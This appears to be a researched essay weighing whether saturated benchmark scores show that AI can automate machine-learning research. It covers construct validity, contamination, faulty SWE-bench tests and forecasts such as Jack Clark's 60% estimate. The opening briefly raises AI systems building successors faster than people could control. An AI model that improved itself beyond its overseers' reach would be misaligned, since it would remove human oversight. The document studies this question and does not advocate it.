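# Whether saturated scores on SWE-bench, CORE-Bench and MLE-bench show that AI can automate machine-learning research

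## What is being claimed and what would count as evidence

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and improving AI systems. It includes engineering, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, and research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. The companies that build the most advanced systems want AI to do more of this work. OpenAI, for instance, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If AI systems could do all of this work, they might build better successors faster than people could follow or control. Outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies, so much of the public argument about how close AI is to full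 automation of AI R&D rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the AI system receives a project's code and a user's report of a bug or missing feature, and must edit the code to resolve it. The edit succeeds if it passes the project's tests. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) covers 90 published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The system receives the code and data behind each paper, and must get the code to run and then answer questions about the results. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The system wins a medal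 if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

The best system resolved about 2% of SWE-bench's tasks in 2023 and 93.9% in spring 2026, and scores on CORE-Bench and MLE-bench also rose steeply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cites these rises in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Whether the scores support that forecast depends on what "automation" means and on how surprising the scores would be if automation were still far off.

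### What a score is a score of

Most of today's scores come from agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, running commands and reading the results. An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a procedure to follow. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. When Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran one model, GPT-4o, on MLE-bench, it won medals in 0.8% of attempts with one general-purpose scaffold, 4.4% with another, and 8.7% with a scaffold built for Kaggle contests. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports similarly large differences and concludes that scaffolding alone does not produce skills that transfer. The scaffold's contribution may not matter to a company that only wants the work done, since it can write scaffolds too, but it matters for predicting how a system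 will do on work for which nobody has yet built one.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near the highest attainable score that they no longer distinguish the best systems. That maximum is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading systems become impossible to tell apart. A gap half the size of its uncertainty gives 0.78. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had a value of 0.7 or higher. A high value can mean that the systems have mastered the task or that the test is too small and noisy to show the differences that remain, so Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself.

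Even real mastery of a benchmark's tasks may show little about ability beyond them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark designers start from a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, choose a task to represent it, such as school word problems, pick a metric, such as an exact match with the right answer, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Readers can easily miss the gap between a score and an ability because most AI researchers, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

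Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. All three benchmarks draw on public material, so the training data may include bug fixes or winning contest entries for the tested tasks, in which case the model's score may overstate its skill.

A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check quickly and easily. Benchmark designers depend on such tasks. Jimenez and colleagues observe that a good benchmark must be hard for existing models but easy to mark. AI is also advancing fastest on these tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. In open-ended research, the researcher must also choose the approach, judge the evidence and decide what counts as success. A benchmark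 of verifiable tasks therefore tests the part of AI R&D where AI is likely to perform best.

### Three claims of different strength

"AI can automate AI research" may mean any of three things, and people often offer an argument for one as if it settled another.

The engineering claim is that AI can do many of the engineering tasks within AI R&D. Toner and colleagues give examples from leading companies, such as writing code for experiments, monitoring runs to keep them from crashing, fixing bugs and collecting datasets. They distinguish these from the work of research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Clark makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI can now automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knows how much of the research it can automate.

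The speed-up claim is that AI makes human researchers faster, which could be true even if AI finished few tasks alone. If AI finished many tasks but people spent the hours they saved on checking the output, the claim could be false.

The full-automation claim is that AI can carry out AI R&D from choosing the question to producing the finished result, with no human involvement. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines this as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its rate of technical progress fall by less than 25%, a threshold she concedes is arbitrary. She uses farming to explain why a large speed-up does not amount to automation. Removing the machines would probably cut crop yields by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them by 100%, because machines cannot run a farm alone. Cotra calls the point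 at which machines can make any headway alone "adequacy", and the point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people "parity". Full automation, as she defines it, lies somewhat beyond parity. She thought AI agents were already adding to productivity at AI companies but had not reached even adequacy, though she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that they had.

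Some companies distinguish between these claims in their safety rules. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists accelerating machine-learning R&D and automating it as separate thresholds, and in October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch reported that the model had reached neither. OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement is triggered by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational model improvement caused by AI. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) quotes and criticises this threshold.

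Each claim needs different evidence. Scores on SWE-bench, CORE-Bench and MLE-bench are evidence about the engineering claim, as are scores on other machine-learning tasks that a program can mark, such as making a training run faster. Testing the speed-up claim requires measuring people's output with and without AI, or the pace at which a company's systems improve. Testing the full-automation claim requires tasks in which the agent chooses the approach and judges its own results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing AI-only teams with human-only and mixed teams on the same work. If the mixed teams did better than the AI-only teams, people would still be adding something.

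### How far saturation should move an estimate

It is tempting to reason that saturated scores are just what one would expect if AI could automate research, and so they support the idea. The first half may be right, but it is only half of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the general rule. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the support. How probable the evidence is on either hypothesis alone does not matter. In this case the ratio is the probability of saturation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of saturation if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by that ratio yields the odds one should give it afterwards:

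odds after = odds before × (probability of saturation if true ÷ probability of saturation if false)

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works for the full-automation claim, with the end of 2028 as the deadline. Suppose someone starts at 30%. (The author of the Redwood Research forecast gave a figure a bit below that in 2026, but with recent AI progress already in view, so it serves only to show that 30% is not an outlandish number.) Suppose also that saturation is 95% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. In 1,000 imagined cases, the outcomes fall like this:

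| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores saturate | 285 | 420 | 705 |
| Scores stay low | 15 | 280 | 295 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The scores saturate in 705 cases, and the claim is true in 285 of those, or about 40%. In the 295 cases where the scores stay low, the claim is true in 15, or about 5%. Saturation therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by about 1.6, while persistent low scores would have divided them by 8. This makes saturation weak evidence for the claim, though low scores would have been strong evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation makes a related point about medical tests. A positive result for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient has it, but that probability can still be low.

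The result is lopsided because of the kind of tasks in the benchmarks. Siegel and colleagues describe reproducing existing work as a necessary step towards novel research, and easier than the research itself. An agent that cannot rerun a paper's code probably could not write the next paper, but an agent that can may still be unable to choose a research topic.

Almost all the room for disagreement is over the 60% figure, the probability of saturation without full automation. Someone who puts it at 20% should raise their probability of full automation from 30% to about 67%, while someone who puts it at 90% should raise theirs only to about 31%. No one can measure this figure, but there is some evidence that it is not small. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading models were already saturating many earlier coding benchmarks but had failed to automate the job of a software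 engineer. Akhtar and colleagues found that the top scores were close together on nearly half of their 60 benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because most of those benchmarks have nothing to do with research.

One also cannot simply multiply the ratios for the three benchmarks together, because the results are unlikely to be independent. All three benchmarks reward an agent for writing and running code, so one improvement in coding skill could raise every score. Once the first benchmark has saturated, saturation of the other two is less surprising whether or not the claim is true. If the results were independent, multiplying the three ratios of 1.6 would give about 4, and the estimate would rise from 30% to about 63%.

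The same scores are much better evidence for the engineering claim. A system probably could not fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench without real skill at fixing code, unless it had memorised the fixes.

### The steps from a score to the conclusion

The inference from saturated benchmarks to automated research has three steps. If any step fails, scores could saturate even though AI cannot fully automate machine-learning research.

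A high score is evidence of skill only if it comes from the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. It could instead come from contamination, faulty tests, or a scaffold that suits that benchmark and little else.

The skill a benchmark tests must also make up enough of AI R&D. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues say that MLE-bench does not cover the full range of that work. Its contests supply clear problem statements, clean data and a clear metric, whereas in real AI R&D finding the data and the metric is often part of the task. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out generating and ranking research ideas. They conclude that scores can show that automation is getting closer, but perhaps not how far away it is. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds the same weakness in forecasts, which rely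 heavily on what is easy to measure.

**From research work to faster or unaided progress.** Even if AI can do a large share of research tasks, overall progress speeds up only if the remaining tasks, the supply of computing power and the need to check results do not hold it back. Progress continues without people only if AI can do every task it depends on. Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about whether these conditions are met. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one camp of experts expected rapid progress to high degrees of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

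## The argument from fast-rising scores to automated AI research

Clark published his forecast on 4 May 2026 in his newsletter, Import AI. His company is trying to automate AI research, but he relies mainly on public information, such as research papers and released products, so outsiders can check most of his evidence.

### From rising scores to a 60% forecast

Clark starts with how fast the scores rose:

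| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (spring 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

On these figures, only SWE-bench and CORE-Bench are close to saturation. One of CORE-Bench's authors declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, but the best system on MLE-bench still failed to win a medal in more than a third of its attempts.

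Clark finds the same upward curve on tests closer to building AI models. These include PostTrainBench, in which agents give small language models further training, and an Anthropic test of how much an AI system can speed up a training program. He expects rapid improvement where AI has so far shown only early promise, as in a small Anthropic experiment in which agents did AI safety research, because the older benchmarks "once looked like this, too". By his figures, scores on CORE-Bench rose from about a fifth of its tasks to nearly all of them in fifteen months, and scores on SWE-bench rose from almost none to nearly all in about two and a half years.

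These scores matter for the forecast because Clark believes that AI research is mostly engineering. As he describes it, researchers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the computing power, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Much of the rest is rerunning known experiments with different settings, which software can help choose. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Clark therefore thinks it is a safe bet that AI systems with little creativity could still improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

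An agent must be able to string these tasks together as well as do each one. Clark cites time horizons as evidence of this ability. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the time horizon at about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 12 hours for one released in early 2026. Many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours. One agent can also supervise several others, so AI systems can take on projects too large for a single agent.

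Clark's 60% is his overall judgement after looking at all of these premises, not a calculation from them. He gives 30% for the end of 2027. Together the two figures imply about a 43% chance (30 ÷ 70) that automated AI R&D arrives in 2028 if it has not arrived by the end of 2027. He does not go higher for 2027 because he thinks progress needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way". If automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that today's methods have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

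He also points out weaknesses in his evidence. One of the skills he cites is writing fast low-level code for AI chips, which he says suits AI unusually well because a program can easily verify the result. On creativity, he describes a project in which mathematicians had an AI system try about 700 open problems. The system produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians considered interesting. He concedes that mathematics and computer science may suit discovery by AI better than other fields do.

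### Whether the benchmarks' flaws cancel out

Clark accepts that every benchmark has "some idiosyncratic flaws" and relies on the trend across all of them. An idiosyncratic flaw affects only one benchmark. For example, one may have tests that reject correct solutions, while another has questions that give away their answers. If the flaws are unrelated, some push scores up and others push them down, so the average is more accurate than any single score. But averaging doesn't remove a flaw that all the benchmarks share.

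A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a benchmark typically misjudges ability by 10 points, and that s is the share of the variance (the squared error) that comes from a cause common to all the benchmarks. The typical error in the average of n benchmarks is then

10 × √(s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Number of benchmarks | Typical error if nothing is shared (s = 0) | Typical error if half the variance is shared (s = 0.5) |
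|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

Averaging a hundred benchmarks cuts the error to a tenth of a single benchmark's if their errors are unrelated. If the benchmarks share half their error variance, the error never falls below 7.1 points, however many are added, and most of the possible improvement comes from the first few. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the shared fraction, s, for the tests that Clark cites.

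Clark relies on the trend in scores, so a benchmark flaw would mislead him only if its effect also grew over time. Faulty tasks in a fixed benchmark hold scores down by roughly the same amount every year, so they cannot produce a rise. Contamination can raise scores over time because the answers to a public benchmark spread across the web, and this can happen to many benchmarks at once.

Automatic grading is another possible source of shared error. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked, but the projects could not easily use it as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR suggests that automatic scoring may therefore lead many benchmarks to overestimate agents' practical ability. In a later METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026),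 project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and the study reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench. A gap between automatic scores and practical ability makes the scores too high, but it would exaggerate their rise only if it had widened as models improved.

Training on verifiable tasks produces real skill, but it causes a different problem. Companies can train a model by rewarding it whenever a program confirms that it has succeeded, which helps explain why AI advances fastest on the kind of task found in benchmarks. Scores may then rise on every benchmark at once because models have become better at those tasks, while AI improves much more slowly at work that no program can grade. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes this pattern in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference lecture, and gives creativity as the clearest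 example of something nobody knows how to verify. He compares a research field that judges its work by benchmarks to people searching under streetlights.

A defender of Clark can reply that the tests have different weaknesses, yet scores rose on all of them. A memorised bug fix helps on SWE-bench but not in making a training program run faster, and a scaffold written for Kaggle contests doesn't help get an old paper's code running. If one of these weaknesses had driven the rise, scores on the tests without it should have lagged behind. There is also evidence from outside the benchmarks. Clark reports that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro later in 2026, states that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's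 codebase by May of that year.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that contamination explains most of the rise. It does not address the selection of gradable tasks, because a program can score nearly all the tests in Clark's collection. Adding more benchmarks of this kind gives a better estimate of ability at verifiable tasks, but it does not sample the other tasks in AI research. How much that matters depends on how much of AI research those other tasks make up.

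### How much of AI research is engineering

The idea that engineering makes up most of the work had support before the scores rose. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen reported conversations with eight AI researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They considered forming hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that these take relatively little of a project's time. Coding and debugging were just as important and took much longer, even for senior researchers.

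Owen, who works at Epoch AI, also showed them sample tasks from evaluations then under development. One task was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, train the model further and measure its performance. Another was to find a bug in machine-learning code caused by the timing of operations on a graphics chip. Six of the eight predicted that an AI system able to pass such evaluations on its own would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours. Some of their descriptions implied about half of those hours. One researcher said of the model-changing task that "60% of my time would be automated".

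Others expected much less. One participant thought the same task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and added that the hardest bugs are the ones where code runs without an error message but gives mathematically wrong results. Two objected that their own work depended on more open-ended problems, and that an AI that could only pass the evaluations would do little to automate it.

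Eight interviews are too few to show how AI researchers in general spend their time, and most participants did not expect AI to reach this level soon. Their answers are still useful because they gave them before anyone knew how the scores would turn out. The answers support the claim that engineering takes most of the hours, but not the further claim that AI could do without the remaining work, which the same people called vital. One participant also explained how the two kinds of work depend on each other. If an agent tries a new network design and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. Someone must judge which it is before choosing the next experiment.

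Even the link between SWE-bench and machine-learning research was disputed early on. In an online discussion in 2024, one participant predicted that by the time SWE-bench scores reached 90%, AI would be able to automate at least 40% of the machine-learning research workflow and AI software would be progressing at least 2.5 times as fast. Another replied that the benchmark's tasks differ from research work in various ways, so it was far from obvious when the benchmark would saturate relative to the automation of research. By the end of 2024, although no one had measured how the benchmark relates to research in the meantime, the first participant had cut the prediction to about 15% automation and 25% faster progress. The new prediction was for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the tasks.

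The best recent case for the engineering premise compares AI research to mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that AI has advanced mostly in the parts of mathematics where a proof or counterexample settles a well-defined problem, and much less in asking new questions. But even without that ability, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that the same kind of skill is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts and often value a solved problem mainly for the theory it leads to, whereas AI companies want training methods that work, which they can test by experiment even if nobody understands why they work.

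He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers introduced it in 2017, but many had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. Attention lets a model draw on distant parts of a text and makes training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If Douglas is right, even one of the field's rare breakthroughs came partly from combining known ideas and testing the result, which AI now does very well.

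Patel's argument weakens the objection about gradable tasks more than Clark's does, because Clark says that new ideas are rarely necessary, whereas Patel says that AI can find many of them by persistent search. Testing a change on a small model takes little computing power, but one of Owen's participants pointed out that some methods fail on small models and work only at very large scale. A search guided by small experiments would discard those methods. Companies can run far fewer experiments at full scale, so someone has to judge in advance which ones are worth the computing power.

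### The step to no human involvement

Clark's confidence in automated engineering is easier to justify than his 60%, because the 60% also covers whatever research is left once the engineering is done. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley makes this objection in the most substantial published reply to the essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not "research taste and creativity". Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He also doubts that models will develop a long-term research agenda that leads through several breakthroughs.

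Bradley considers all of Clark's evidence consistent with this more modest outcome. If both outcomes made the evidence equally likely, it would not favour Clark's forecast. Bradley accepts that AI could make progress without taste by treating research as a search and using enough computing power. But the number of possible ideas is huge, and he thinks creativity narrows the search so much that AI without it would speed up research only modestly. Clark acknowledged that his evidence is thinnest on insights that change a whole field, but said that even if AI improved only at engineering, it would still produce companies that move faster and need fewer people. His reply defends the speed-up claim but does not give the estimate for full automation the support it needs.

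In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark argue that even if AI never acquires good research taste, people who spend nearly all their time choosing directions could each steer far more work than before. They also suggest that AI may eventually learn taste, as it learned to explain jokes. To test this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

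The gain over five months is evidence that models' judgement can improve along with their coding skill. The comparison with people is much less favourable to the models than it looks, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark say that the first set does not compare like with like, and they accept that more data and computing power might not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher. They think a lasting stall is unlikely, since none of the trends they measure has yet flattened.

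The disagreement is partly about what would count as success. Clark at one point defines automated AI R&D as a leading model being able to train its own successor. Narayanan notes that this could mean very different things. A language model might propose many small changes to an existing design, test them automatically and keep those that help, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search", an automated search for better settings. Or AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now go into AI. A company could achieve the first without coming near the second, and Clark does not make clear which he means. The 60% is much easier to defend for a model that can repeat a known recipe than for one that could keep the whole field advancing.

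People who accept the same trends also reach different estimates. A Redwood Research forecaster roughly doubled his estimated probability of full automation by the end of 2028 after seeing AI's recent progress, but his new estimate was still only about half of Clark's.

Clark has since grown more confident. In October 2026 the Hindi news outlet Patrika reported in *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026) that he now thinks AI could be improving itself without human help by 2027, a year earlier than he had estimated. The same month, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) told an audience of economists and policymakers that AI was already contributing to its own development. He cited results in mathematics, biology and robotics to support his wider claim that AI is starting to speed up science as a whole. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,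 There's No Time*, described many other people rethinking their forecasts in response to a METR report on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Favaro and Clark had already written that public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within the companies.

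## SWE-bench: what a score on software repairs measures

SWE-bench scores have risen further than scores on the other two benchmarks, and Clark calls SWE-bench a "reliable proxy" for general coding competency. How good a proxy it is depends on what the tasks require a system to do and whether a system can score without doing it.

### One task from start to score

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and request features. GitHub calls each report or request an issue and each proposed code change a pull request. A project's maintainers decide which pull requests to merge into the official version. Every SWE-bench task comes from an issue that somebody has already resolved with a merged pull request.

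OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function named kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the function used a variable before assigning it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. It must find the fault and edit the code without seeing the tests that decide its score.

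When the agent finishes, a program runs those tests. Some failed on the old code and must now pass. In this case, one calls kernS on the same text and checks that it returns the right algebraic expression. The rest, known as regression tests, passed on the old code and must still pass, to confirm that the edit has not broken anything else. If any test fails, the agent gets no credit for the task. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks the agent resolves.

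Jimenez and colleagues looked for such tasks in about 90,000 pull requests from the benchmark's 12 projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes 33, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

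The projects' own tests make scoring quick, but developers wrote them to check one specific fix, often after a discussion the agent cannot read. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that one function ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on. An agent that reads only the user's report has almost no chance of producing that wording.

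### How OpenAI chose 500 tasks

Because of tasks like this, OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was underestimating AI systems. In 2024 it worked with 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and for how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a rating of 2 or more. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. It then selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could and drawing the rest at random. These 500 tasks make up SWE-bench Verified, the version that companies usually mean when they report a SWE-bench score.

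The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025) count 87% of them as bug fixes in their analysis for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The developers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

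Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain also point out that the screening favours issues with a clear description and an unambiguous solution. This screening made the scoring fairer, but it removed much of the vagueness that engineers deal with every day.

### Whether the 2% and the 93.9% are comparable

The two figures at the ends of the trend come from different tasks and different ways of working. The details of the later one appear in *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model.)

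| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Tasks | 2,294, unscreened | 500, screened |
| Way of working | One patch, written from files that a search program had picked | Agent with tools, at maximum effort |
| Score | 1.96% | 93.9% (average of five runs) |

A search program found files that shared words with the issue and pasted them into Claude 2's input. Claude 2 then wrote its edit in a single response, without being able to explore the code or run anything. Jimenez and colleagues found that, at one typical setting, the search program missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks.

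OpenAI's 2024 results show how much the tasks and the scaffold can each affect a score. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones, so changing the tasks alone doubled its score. Changing the scaffold could have an even larger effect. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. GPT-4 is from the same generation as Claude 2, so a fair starting point for the trend would be well above 2%, and the 92-point rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

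A cleaner comparison uses SWE-bench Verified alone, where the best score in these sources rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 93.9% in April 2026. Even these scores come from different setups. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the benchmark, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, probably because the others would not run reliably. When Epoch AI gave its agents a better scaffold and higher limits on text length in February 2026, their scores improved significantly. Brand and Denain cite DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% with its developer's scaffold. Better scaffolds probably explain part of the 61-point rise, but the rise is too large for them to explain all of it.

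### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had tests or descriptions so faulty that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

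Most of the faulty tasks (35.5% of all tasks audited) had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the type of each variable. The human fix introduced a function named get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. An agent that makes the diagrams work but chooses another name fails at the import, before any diagram is checked.

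Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description left out. In one SymPy task, the issue describes a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic that misses the solution x = 0. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

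OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not clearly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", both later versions of Django.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. In the cases that looked worst, another model checked that GPT-5, which could see the human fix, had not given too much away. All three models could recite the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced a change to Django's rule for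 valid usernames, including the line numbers. A good programmer could work out such a small change from the issue, but could not get the line numbers from the identification number alone.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it gives little idea of how much there is, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered. The first results showed little sign of contamination. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues resolved before and after the start of 2023 and found that Claude 2, when given the right files, did about equally well on both (4.9% and 4.2%). If memorisation came later, as newer models were trained on more text about these projects, it would have steepened the upward trend in scores as well as raising the latest ones.

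### How high a fair score could go

The audit lets us estimate the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a capable solver could earn without luck or leaked answers. If such a solver would fail all 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is 418 ÷ 500, or 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, an average of 469.5 tasks passed per run. Even if it passed all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed an average of at least 51.5 of the 82 faulty ones.

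The best scores of February 2026, about 81%, were below this ceiling. Two months later Mythos Preview scored ten points above the ceiling, and by June its successor, Mythos 5, had reached 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

Leaked answers are the most obvious explanation, given what GPT-5.2 did on the 31 nearly impossible tasks. To check Mythos Preview's results for this, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious patches. *Section 6* reports that the pass rates stayed stable however strict the filter was, and that Mythos Preview remained ahead of the other models. This counts against the model having mostly copied its answers. It is less reassuring about the faulty tasks, because a filter that looks for copied code could miss a solution that the model wrote itself using one parameter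 name it remembered.

Some passes may come from good guesses. The name get_annotation is natural for a function that reads type annotations, and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess it. An agent that fixes one bug in a function and then checks the rest carefully may also find the two bugs that the issue did not mention, which would be a useful skill even though the task was not designed to measure it.

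It is also possible that the audit was too strict. In 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid, although they applied a deliberately strict standard to get an upper estimate. From this they put the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark at between 5% and 10%, against the 16.4% that follows from OpenAI's audit. The difference changes the calculation a good deal:

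| Share of tasks that are faulty | Attainable ceiling | Fewest faulty tasks passed at a score of 93.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Brand and Denain's lower figure) | 95% | 0 |
| 10% (Brand and Denain's higher figure) | 90% | about 20 |
| 16.4% (OpenAI's audit) | 83.6% | about 52 |

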